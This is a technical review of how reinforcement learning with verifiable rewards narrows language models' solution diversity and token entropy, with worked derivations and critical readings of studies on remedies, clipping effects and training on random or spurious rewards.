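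The jump from 1.8% to 21.2% probably overstates the effect of the particular opening a little. Without a supplied opening, the final PPO model solved only 6.0% of the puzzles by any route in this test, compared with its usual 28.5%, so part of the gain may come from getting the model started. With the GRPO model, naming an opening lowered success by any route from 43.4% to 35.4%, which suggests that steering a model away from its most common opening reduces its success even when it can use the alternative.

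Zhou and Li divided the PPO model's rise in solve probability between changes in access and execution, and found that execution accounted for 65.5% of it. Training made the model better at finishing its calculations, but it also narrowed the choice of where to begin.

Ordinary mathematics problems show a similar pattern, although no program can list all their solutions. In one GSM8K problem, someone bakes too many cookies, drops five and has 110 left. A 7-billion-parameter base model worked backward from the 110 in 10 of its 59 correct rollouts. After reinforcement learning, it did so in none of 64 rollouts, and 53 of them set up the same forward equation. When Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model had dropped, it finished correctly 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500.

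Training doesn't always narrow the choice of first calculation much, however. In the OLMo-3 series, where reinforcement learning followed two other stages of fine-tuning, the entropy of that choice fell only from 1.19 after the first stage to 1.14 at the end, while pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3%.

### Why correct solutions compete

As Dymetman noted, a right-or-wrong reward alone does not favour a varied policy over a narrow one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states this as a theorem: every policy that puts all its probability on correct solutions maximizes the expected reward. A policy could therefore keep its mixture of correct solutions and still reach the maximum. The pressure to narrow comes from the way training moves the policy toward that maximum.

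Suppose the policy chooses among whole solutions with a softmax. Each solution has a score z, called a logit, and its probability p is exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all solutions. Let J be the total probability of being correct, which is also the expected reward when correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Raising the logit of one correct solution by a small amount has two effects per unit of increase:

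- its own probability rises by p(1 − p);
- the other correct solutions, which together have probability J − p, lose p(J − p).

The net gain in J is p(1 − p) − p(J − p) = p(1 − J). Gradient ascent raises each correct solution's logit in proportion to this gain, so the logits of solutions that are already common grow faster.

If two correct solutions start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, then J = 0.4 and their logits initially grow at rates of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities therefore grows at 0.12. If all failures count as a single outcome, the equations can be solved exactly. When the policy reaches 90% accuracy, the more likely solution has a probability of 80%, and the other has risen and fallen back to 10%. At 99% accuracy, they have about 95% and 4%. The ratio between them has grown from 3 to 24, even though the verifier rewarded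 both equally throughout.

The KL-regularized optimum from the first section would keep the ratio at 3 to 1, which gives probabilities of about 74% and 25% at 99% accuracy. The KL penalty changes where training should end up, but training may get there slowly. The penalty's effect on each logit is proportional to β and to the solution's current probability, so it is weakest for solutions that have become rare.

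The formula is a special case of one in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the divergence as exponential and self-accelerating, even with equal rewards. This is an overstatement for a right-or-wrong verifier, because the factor 1 − J shrinks toward zero as J approaches 1. In the example, once accuracy reaches 99%, the log-ratio grows at about 0.009, less than a tenth of its initial rate.

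A language model also differs from a softmax over whole solutions because it builds them from tokens, with parameters that many solutions share. Small groups of rollouts add the bias against unsampled methods described earlier. The simple model fits the choice of an opening better, since that choice depends on only a few tokens. Zhou and Li derive a growth rate of q(m − M) for this choice, where q is the access to a family, m is its success rate once entered, and M is the average success rate over all openings, weighted by access. If half the attempts that use an opening are correct and the average is 0.6, the rate is negative, so the policy learns to avoid that opening.

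### The same loss in five kinds of task

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark for testing this on more than one puzzle. Its verifiers check whether a solution is correct and identify which solution the model found. Besides Countdown, the tasks are colouring a graph, writing a one-line Python function that returns a factor of each input, solving an equation with steps from a menu, and choosing snack ingredients within nutritional limits.

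Their main measure of diversity is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. If q is each solution's share of the correct answers, this is 1 minus the sum of q². In the example above, it starts at 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375 and falls to about 0.08 when accuracy reaches 99%. Unlike a count of distinct solutions, this measure doesn't rise just because a model is right more often.

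D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with GRPO and two variants, five times each. Average diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method. On the Python task, the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterward. The models gave only short final answers, so the results don't measure variety in long chains of reasoning, although in Countdown and the equation task the answer includes the steps.

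Large commercial models also repeat the same few solutions on these tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each and was right all 1,024 times, but it gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Nobody outside the company can compare the model with an earlier version of itself, so outsiders can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused this repetition.

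### Attempts to keep or recover solutions

Zhou and Li tried to recover variety from the final PPO model without further training. On 100 puzzles with 64 rollouts each, the model had a pass@1 of 27.8% and coverage of 11.1%. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Change to the final model | Pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a different valid method | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| Force a different first operator | +0.8 | −0.7 |
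| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| Mix in the step-50 model's token scores during reasoning | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Average layers 20–28 with their step-50 weights | +2.6 | +4.1 |
| Take half the rollouts from the step-50 model | −11.7 | +10.0 |

Averaging the layers worked best among the changes that kept accuracy. It raised coverage by more than the margin of error, but not pass@1. Zhou and Li conclude that changes aimed at early reasoning succeed where surface changes such as prompting fail, but the table only partly supports this. Mixing in the earlier model's scores, which they count as a success, helped no more than prompting for a different method, although the estimate for prompting was less certain. Averaging layers also affects every step of the calculation, so its success doesn't show that the openings were responsible. Much higher temperatures recovered more coverage.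 In a separate test with 320 rollouts, a temperature of 2.0 with a filter against very unlikely tokens raised coverage from about 11% to 19%, while pass@1 fell from 28% to 24%.

Zhou and Li also fine-tuned the GRPO run's starting model on solutions written by the solver, up to four per puzzle. Its coverage was 70.9% and its pass@1 was 33.3%, compared with 26.8% and 42.9% for the final GRPO model. So a model of this size can produce many of a puzzle's solutions, at least at somewhat lower accuracy. But the fine-tuned model had been shown alternative solutions that the GRPO model had to find itself. When they continued with GRPO from the fine-tuned model, the entropy of its responses fell to only 0.085 nats, which suggests that the narrowing started again.

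Other remedies change the training itself. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the policy to spread probability more evenly over correct solutions. It shifts some of the advantage from more probable correct rollouts to less probable ones. Suppose a group contains one correct rollout of each kind from the example, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. At a penalty strength of 0.2, the first gets 0.9 times its usual advantage and the second gets 1.1 times.

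They compared the method with GRPO on three models and five mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher with the method. Pass@1 was about the same on the two larger models and 2 points lower on the smallest. Their main results don't include scores for the models before training, so it isn't clear whether the method prevents a loss or only reduces it. On ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that the method barely changed average diversity, though they used a very small model and didn't tune the penalty for these tasks. A likely weakness is that the method can only reward a rare solution if it appears in the current group.

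*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related correction, which divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. This cancels the factor p in the growth rate. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one, while the corrected version covered all four. The correction requires a rule for when two outcomes are the same, which is easy to write for a grid but hard to write for mathematical arguments.

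The replay method of d'Aliberti and colleagues saves one example of each correct solution the model finds for a training problem and keeps training on the saved examples with equal weight. The model can therefore keep learning from a solution without having to find it again. With Qwen2.5-3B, adding replay to a GRPO variant raised average pass@8 by 28 points and diversity by 0.13. On the smallest model, weighting examples by how often the model found them, rather than equally, gave about 0.3 fewer distinct solutions per problem in eight tries, with no clear difference in accuracy. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, replay helped a good deal on three tasks but made little difference on the snack task, where the model was already accurate and varied.

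The same experiments tested the KL penalty at strengths up to β = 0.3, which is 300 times the 0.001 that Yue and colleagues used. On the snack task, the smallest model started with a diversity of 0.91 and ended at 0.93 under the strongest penalty, with a pass@8 of 82.5%. Replay did worse on this task, with a diversity of 0.56 and a pass@8 of 79.7%. On the equation task, the same penalty limited pass@8 to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for replay. A strong penalty preserves the starting model's mistakes as well as its variety, as the formula for the optimum implies.

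### When dropping a strategy helps

The formula q(m − M) also describes a useful change, since a policy should move toward a strategy when it works much better than another on a problem. The *Select and Improve* experiment described earlier shows how much a model can gain from this when different problems need different strategies.

The problems used arithmetic modulo 11, with made-up symbols in place of the numbers. Evaluation problems gave a starting value and a list of operations to apply, which suits forward reasoning. Inversion problems gave the result and asked for the starting value, which suits backward reasoning. On problems of six to nine steps, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the mixed models from 47% to nearly 96%. The models learned to match the strategy to the problem in only about 40 training steps, and they kept improving after that.

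Here too, success depends on both access and execution. Models that had learned only one strategy give a rough idea of each contribution:

| Accuracy on problems of 6–9 steps | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reasoning on evaluation | 97% | 99% |
| Forward reasoning on inversion | 11% | 11% |
| Backward reasoning on evaluation | 12% | 12% |
| Backward reasoning on inversion | 39% | 96% |

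With equal numbers of both problem types, a model that picked strategies at random would solve about 40% of the problems. Always choosing the better strategy would alone raise this to 68%, better execution alone would raise it to about 54%, and the two together would raise it to 98%. Better choices contribute more than better execution, but much of the gain requires both, because improved backward reasoning helps little if the model applies it to the wrong problems.

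These models became less varied on each problem but kept both strategies overall. Counting strategies across a whole dataset can fail to distinguish this from the loss of a strategy. When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the rollouts used forward reasoning. The models must have used backward reasoning on the other problems, because they remained nearly perfect on the mixture, but the count alone looks like a drift toward one strategy.

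The experiment used one small model, two strategies that rarely work equally well, and a KL penalty of 0.05. Its good outcome doesn't hold in every case, and the paper cites earlier work in which training converged on a single output format that was not always the best. In Countdown, several openings can lead to a correct answer on the same puzzle, so a policy can stop using one of them without having learned anything about which puzzles that opening suits.

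## The fall of entropy during training

Without a complete list of solutions to check against, most researchers watch for narrowing by tracking policy entropy, which takes little compute to record and usually falls fast. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that this fall limits how good a model can become, and that researchers can predict the limit early in training.

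Researchers trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems and tested them on eight benchmarks. By default, the runs had no KL penalty and no entropy bonus (a term that rewards the policy for high entropy). Over 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, 94% of the fall and 93% of the gain had occurred.

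### Predicting the score from entropy

When Cui and colleagues plotted the benchmark score R against the entropy H, the points fell close to the curve

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy exp(H) is 1, so the curve has a ceiling of b − a. Suppose a model scores 20% when its entropy is 0.6 and 40% when its entropy is 0.1. Then a is 0.279, b is 0.708 and the ceiling is 42.9%. The run has used up five-sixths of its entropy, and the curve leaves it less than three more points to gain.

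A policy with zero entropy (H = 0) always writes the same output for a given prompt, so GRPO has nothing to learn from and learning must stop. Surprisingly, the early steps of a run predict the score at which learning stops. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. For one model, the curve was the same under three training algorithms but changed with the training data.

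The close fit between score and entropy is weaker evidence of a causal link than it looks. Both change quickly and then level off, in almost the same proportions, and any two quantities that do this will form a smooth curve when plotted against each other, whether or not one drives the other. The exponential shape adds little evidence, because exp(H) is close to the straight line 1 + H when entropy is low. At an entropy of 0.25, the two give 1.28 and 1.25.

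Cui and colleagues also say that the relation may not be universal, since other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with off-policy training data. They attribute the ceiling to letting entropy run out, rather than to a limit of reinforcement learning itself, so they investigated why entropy runs out.

### Why likely tokens with high advantage lower entropy

*CE-GPPO* (2025) gives the derivation for a single position in the text. It uses the softmax described earlier, with tokens in place of whole solutions, and assumes that training can change each token's logit without affecting the others.

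1. Raising one token's logit slightly changes the entropy H at a rate of −p(ln p + H), where p is the token's probability. Since H is the average of −ln p, this rate is negative for tokens that are more likely than is typical at that position, and positive for less likely ones.
2. If an update changes each logit by d, the changes in entropy add up to approximately −Cov(ln p, d). The covariance is positive when the likelier tokens get the larger increases.
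3. An ordinary policy-gradient update changes each logit by d = ηpA, where η is the learning rate and A is the token's advantage.

Putting the last two steps together gives

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln p, pA)

The natural policy gradient, a related method, uses d = ηA, without the factor p. With either method, entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also tend to have high advantage.

If a position has only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.325 nats. If training rewards the likely token and raises its probability to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.199. If training instead rewards the unlikely token and raises its probability to 0.2, entropy rises to 0.500. The formula gives the same directions. With a reward of 1 for the likely token and 0 for the other, the rewards minus their mean are +0.1 and −0.9, and their covariance with ln p is +0.198. Swapping the rewards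 makes it −0.198. Once the initially unlikely token passes 0.5, further reward lowers entropy again because that token is now the likely one.

A pretrained model's most probable outputs are usually better than its less probable ones, so the covariance should be positive. Cui and colleagues checked this by training Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch, so that clipping had no effect, and treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout, though it was large while entropy was falling fast and smaller later. It was also larger on easy problems than on hard ones, which fits the earlier finding that updates on problems the model can already solve cause much of the narrowing.

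The derivation assumes separate logits, but a real language model shares parameters between tokens and contexts. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives bounds on entropy change without this assumption. The formula also describes only small, unclipped updates, so it misses changes in entropy that occur when the rewards are random.

### Holding back a few tokens

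A very small share of tokens has most of the effect on entropy. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average covariance per token was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.654. Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that target high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov randomly selects some of them, about two in every 10,000 of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-covariance tokens in the update but penalizes changes in their probabilities relative to the policy that generated the rollouts.

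| Average score over seven mathematics benchmarks (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These are the paper's averages. A plain mean of its benchmark scores differs by up to 1.3 points, but both remedies are still ahead. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off near zero, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. On AIME 2024, the larger model scored 36.8% with KL-Cov and 21.8% with GRPO. The ceiling at H = 0 therefore applies to training without intervention, and the same model can exceed it with a different training method.

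These remedies don't prevent every failure. In runs by Verma, a practitioner, one model trained with Clip-Cov did well early on, but its responses later became much shorter.

### Adding up the rises and falls

The covariance formula gives the net change in entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* instead estimates the change from each token's update, then adds up the increases and decreases separately. It calls the two totals the entropy flow. The direction depends on the token's probability and on the sign of its advantage:

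| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Token more likely than is typical | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Token less likely than is typical | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

"More likely than is typical" means −ln p is below the entropy at that position. In the two-token example, this is true of any token with a probability above 0.72. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, derive a slightly more exact dividing line. They also tested the four cases by changing how clipping treated each kind of token, and entropy moved in the predicted directions. Their formula becomes the covariance result again when averaged over the tokens the policy might draw, so entropy flow describes the same mechanism in more detail.

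In GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy started at about 0.25 and dropped sharply within 50 steps. Over those steps, the updates that lowered entropy far outweighed those that raised it. The same thing happened in a version that made one update per batch instead of eight. Clipping has no effect on the first update, so it can't have caused the collapse in that version.

The proposed method, OPEFO, balances the two totals. If the increases in a batch add up to P and the decreases to N, it calculates

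λ = (N − P) / (N + P)

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. With P = 1 and N = 3, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. If the imbalance causes the collapse, removing it should hold entropy steady, and in the experiments it did.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Average score, six benchmarks | Pass@64, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 65.6 |
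| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 66.5 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 64.7 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 65.5 |
| OPEFO | 52.4 | 68.4 |

OPEFO scored 6.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO, but 4.6 of those points came from making one update per batch, which did not stop entropy from collapsing. Balancing accounts for at most the other 2.3. The paper's ablation table doesn't show this, because its row for GRPO with one update repeats the scores of GRPO with eight. Compared with the correct scores for GRPO with one update, applying λ only to the entropy-raising updates gained 0.7 points, and applying it only to the entropy-lowering ones gained 0.2.

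The correction also seems too small to add 2.3 points, unless a few early steps with a much larger λ matter a great deal. The paper gives the average λ over training as 0.001, which would change a typical update by about a tenth of a percent. Each method's score also comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks, so differences of a point or two may be partly luck.

### Why a plain entropy bonus often fails

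The traditional way to keep a policy varied is to add an entropy bonus, αH, to the training objective, where α sets its strength. Cui and colleagues tried four values of α. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A value of 0.005 held entropy stable, but the model did no better than with other methods. In the OPEFO comparison, with α at 0.01, entropy went out of control after about 400 steps, while the responses became much longer.

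Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, attribute the problem with the entropy bonus to the size of the vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the policy gives its first choice a probability of 0.99. If the remaining 0.01 goes to one sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.056. If it is spread evenly over all the other tokens, nearly all of them nonsense in context, the entropy is 0.175. The bonus is therefore about three times as large for nonsense as for a real alternative. With the 0.01 spread this way, a solution of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten random ones.

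A plain bonus also applies everywhere, although few positions in a long solution decide how it will continue. Their method, Position-Aware Entropy Calibration (PAEC), changes both things:

1. At each position, it keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, and measures entropy among those.
2. It scores the position by how evenly the probability is spread over these candidates and by how close the top two are.
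3. It gives high-scoring positions more weight in the bonus. The weights are fixed during each update, so the policy can't earn more by manipulating them.
4. It records the weighted entropy over the first training steps and adds a penalty if entropy later falls below a set fraction of that level.

The tests of PAEC used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained for 720 updates, and five mathematics benchmarks. Under majority voting, which takes the most common answer among the samples, PAEC averaged 41.6%, compared with 35.5% for GRPO, 37.8% for the covariance methods, and 38.7% for an entropy bonus with automatically adjusted strength. Removing the penalty lowered PAEC's score to 38.8%, and removing the position weights lowered it to 38.3%, so both parts seem to help.

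The accuracy of single answers improved much less, reaching 32.7% compared with 30.3% for GRPO and 32.4% for the adjusted bonus. Three of the five benchmarks are AIME sets of 30 problems, where one more problem solved by majority vote adds 3.3 points. The right answer can also win more majority votes without the model having kept more ways of reaching it.

Researchers also disagree about which positions matter. Yang and colleagues list connecting words among the tokens with little influence on the solution. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words such as "first", "because" and "however" consistently have high entropy, and treats them as pivotal. Its method adds an entropy term to the advantage, so tokens chosen under uncertainty get more credit. PAEC would probably still select many of the same words, since it selects tokens by their probabilities and not by the type of word.

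### Does low entropy cause learning to stall?

There is good theoretical reason to think that very low entropy slows learning. Chen, Shi and colleagues cite a result that the gradient of the expected reward can be no larger than 2H, where H is the entropy, so at an entropy of 0.01 it is at most 0.02. GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly offsets this, except in groups where all the rollouts are the same.

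Above that extreme, the evidence that entropy controls the score is poor. The two GRPO runs in the OPEFO paper started from the same model, used the same training data and lost nearly all their entropy, but their final scores differed by 4.6 points. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, the gap was 5.3 points. If entropy determined the score, as the fitted curve implies, the scores would have been the same. The runs had different learning rates and numbers of updates per batch, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but it can't be the final entropy.

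Raising entropy doesn't reliably help either. In that comparison, the run with the entropy bonus ended with the highest entropy and the lowest pass@64, more than 10 points below ordinary GRPO. Cui and colleagues found that a KL penalty against the starting model kept entropy stable but made performance worse. They report seeing no relationship between entropy and performance once they had intervened, which is an important qualification to their curve. In one of Verma's runs without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up while accuracy rose and fell repeatedly.

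*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) compares two models trained to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. One earned reward only for the answer, and its entropy dropped sharply. The other also earned reward for following a format, and its entropy stayed higher throughout. They reached similar accuracy, and the second model's higher entropy accompanied longer responses but not better reasoning. Nearly all of its responses contained Python code, up from 35% before training, but it didn't work through the code to get its answer.

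*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) most directly challenges the fitted relation. In a set of training runs with Qwen2.5-3B, higher average entropy was not consistently associated with better or worse performance, and the paper concludes that higher entropy is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for better training. It points out that the average mixes correct rollouts with wrong ones, and reasoning with formatting. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, had already reported accuracy gains both when entropy rose and when it fell. These results count against using the fitted curve to choose a target for entropy or to conclude that a run stalled because its entropy was low, though the curve may still describe a single run without intervention.

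Some of the fall may be useful. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that entropy dropped most at tokens unrelated to the task, while tokens important to the reasoning became more frequent. A model that becomes more certain about formatting, for example, loses entropy without losing any reasoning strategies. But low entropy can also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

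### More varied wording, less varied answers

Entropy per token is a poor measure of how many strategies a model has left. Suppose a model chooses between two methods with equal probability at the start of a 500-token solution and has no uncertainty after that. Its entropy is 0.693 at one position and zero at the other 499, an average of 0.0014. Losing one method would lower the average by 0.0014, too little to notice on a training chart. If the model always used the same method but chose evenly between "therefore" and "so" at ten places, its average entropy would be ten times as high. *LaDi-RL* (2026) makes the same point about rewordings and argues that training should vary whole lines of reasoning rather than single tokens.

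Entropy measured over complete outputs can still be misleading. As *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes, there are far more invalid solutions than valid ones, so a policy can have high entropy by spreading probability over the invalid ones. Entropy can also stay steady in an agent whose reasoning no longer depends on its input.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared token entropy with the entropy of final answers. They drew 32 responses to each question in a set of mathematics benchmarks, grouped them by final answer, and calculated the entropy of the distribution across groups.

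| Model | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, before training | 54.5 | 0.44 | 1.30 |
| ProRL, after training | 65.4 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B, before training | 43.0 | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| DAPO-32B, after training | 61.3 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

In both cases the model became less certain of its next word while its answers became more alike. Token entropy and answer entropy both fell in three other trained models, two called AceReason and one called Skywork. Skywork had lower token entropy but higher answer entropy than the AceReason model of the same size, so the two measures ranked even these models differently.

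Answer entropy can fall because a model has improved. These problems have one right answer, so a model that gets better at them should give more similar answers. If a model is right half the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over five wrong answers, its answer entropy is 1.50. Raising its accuracy to 80% with the same five mistakes lowers the entropy to 0.82, even if the model can still use every method it could before. Wu and colleagues also count unfinished responses as a separate answer, so the answers of a model that finishes more often will usually look more concentrated too.

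The count of solved questions is better evidence of lost coverage. Despite its higher token entropy, the main ProRL model failed on 163 questions that its base model had solved, and solved 36 that the base model had not, with up to thousands of attempts per question.

The concentration is harmful when the answers are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models before and after RLVR. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base models almost never got right. On those questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer, which made correct answers even rarer.

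## Training on random rewards: narrowing without information

Training on random rewards can narrow a policy, even though the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy on average. Under the formula, entropy falls when rewards favour likely tokens, and random rewards favour no token. In one family of models, training on random rewards also raises accuracy a great deal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule. The model started at 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark.

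| Rollouts that earn a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the majority of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| Those matching a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

Rewards for wrong answers still carry some information. Many wrong answers are close to the right one, so rewarding them can reinforce mostly sound reasoning, and a rollout has to reach a readable answer to match one at all. Random rewards don't depend on the rollout, so they carry none. If most of the rewarded rollouts happen to be correct, that doesn't explain the gains, because most of the penalized ones are then correct too, and the two effects cancel on average. The probability of reward hardly affected the eventual gain. Even a probability of 0.001 worked, although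 fewer than 2% of groups of 16 rollouts would then contain any reward.

Most other model families showed no such gains. Llama and OLMo models generally stayed the same or got worse under random and incorrect rewards, and OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model. It also found only marginal gains for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

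### A habit of writing code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions. It could not run the code, so it predicted the output. These solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions in ordinary language. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6%. If each kind of solution had kept its accuracy, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

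Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of code reasoning without any training. When they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B open every solution with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points, while the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. They then trained with the reward withheld from any rollout that contained Python. Format rewards stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected, but incorrect rewards raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. So code can't be the only useful habit that this training brings out. Shao and colleagues suggest that less repetitive text is another.

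With correct rewards, the share of code also rose at first, but it fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Random rewards provide no similar incentive to use less code.

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. A follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* finds that the official chat template substantially lowers the accuracy of the Qwen base models, and concludes that their starting accuracy is probably an underestimate. If training only corrected for the effect of the prompt, the higher score would look like a large improvement in mathematics.

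### Why clipping works against rare tokens

Random rewards push a token's probability up about as often as down, but how far it can move before clipping stops it depends on the starting probability. With a 20% limit in each direction, a token at 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012 and stops losing at 0.008. A token at 0.9 never reaches its upper limit, which is above 1, and would have to fall to 0.72 to reach its lower one. Clipping therefore acts mostly on rare tokens. The upper limit lowers entropy by cutting off their gains, while the lower limit raises it by cutting off their losses.

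In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove both effects for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every token in every context. The proof assumes that one token has nearly all the probability, and the effects then hold with high probability after a single update. Most positions in a language model's output roughly meet this condition. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and 92% after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues trained a model with freshly initialized weights, whose choices were nearly uniform, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy.

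They also measured the two effects in Qwen2.5-3B. After one ordinary update, they copied the model and gave each copy the same second update with different clipping. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006, so equal limits lower entropy overall. In full training runs with random rewards and both limits at 20%, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

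This gives a reason for DAPO's asymmetric clipping, which raises only the upper limit. In DAPO's experiments, this slowed the collapse of entropy. Raising the limit from 20% to 30%, for example, lets a token with probability 0.01 reach 0.013 in one round instead of 0.012. Loosening the lower limit as well would let the probabilities of rare tokens fall further, which would counteract the benefit.

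Park and colleagues tested removing each limit with correct rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing the upper limit raised average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5% and left average accuracy about the same. Removing the lower limit reduced pass@32 to 50.2%, but this drop is within the variation between runs. Each figure averages only three runs. Entropy still fell without the upper limit because correct rewards also narrow the policy.

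### Random rewards without clipping

If random pushes cancel on average, entropy might seem bound to stay constant without clipping. But equal pushes up and down do not have equal effects on entropy. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues derive the expected change for a small unclipped update. For a policy with two options of probability b and 1 − b, the sign depends on

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2b) · ln( b / (1 − b) )

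Entropy falls when Φ is positive, which happens when b is between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises when Φ is negative, which happens outside that range. Random rewards therefore lower the entropy of a fairly balanced policy and raise that of a lopsided one. Any change to a policy at 0.5 makes it less balanced, which lowers its entropy. For a policy at 0.9, suppose that equal steps up or down in the logit move the probability to 0.937 or 0.845. Entropy then goes from 0.325 to either 0.236 or 0.431, which average 0.333, slightly above the starting value. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, entropy rose when the policy started out lopsided but not when it started out balanced.

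At most positions in a language model's output, the probability distribution over next tokens is lopsided, so training on random rewards without clipping should raise entropy. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, entropy rose without clipping and fell with it.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms and found a related result. When two options were equally good, GRPO drifted toward the one that was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under two algorithms that follow the policy gradient without clipping. Under GRPO, accuracy rose with one random seed and fell with another.

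### Does lower entropy explain the accuracy gains?

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping produces the accuracy gain by strengthening habits the model already has. When they disabled clipping in three different ways, two of which used only one update per batch, they found no reliable improvement over 650 steps. Their first version left the exact mechanism open, but their February 2026 revision gives clipping bias as the explanation.

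Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their repeated runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They conclude that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, but that lower entropy doesn't by itself raise accuracy. Park and colleagues' work is consistent with this. They found that random rewards lowered entropy in Llama and OLMo models, which Shao and colleagues had found to gain little or nothing from such rewards. The difficulty of the training data also matters. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on past AIME problems, which are harder than the usual training set, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

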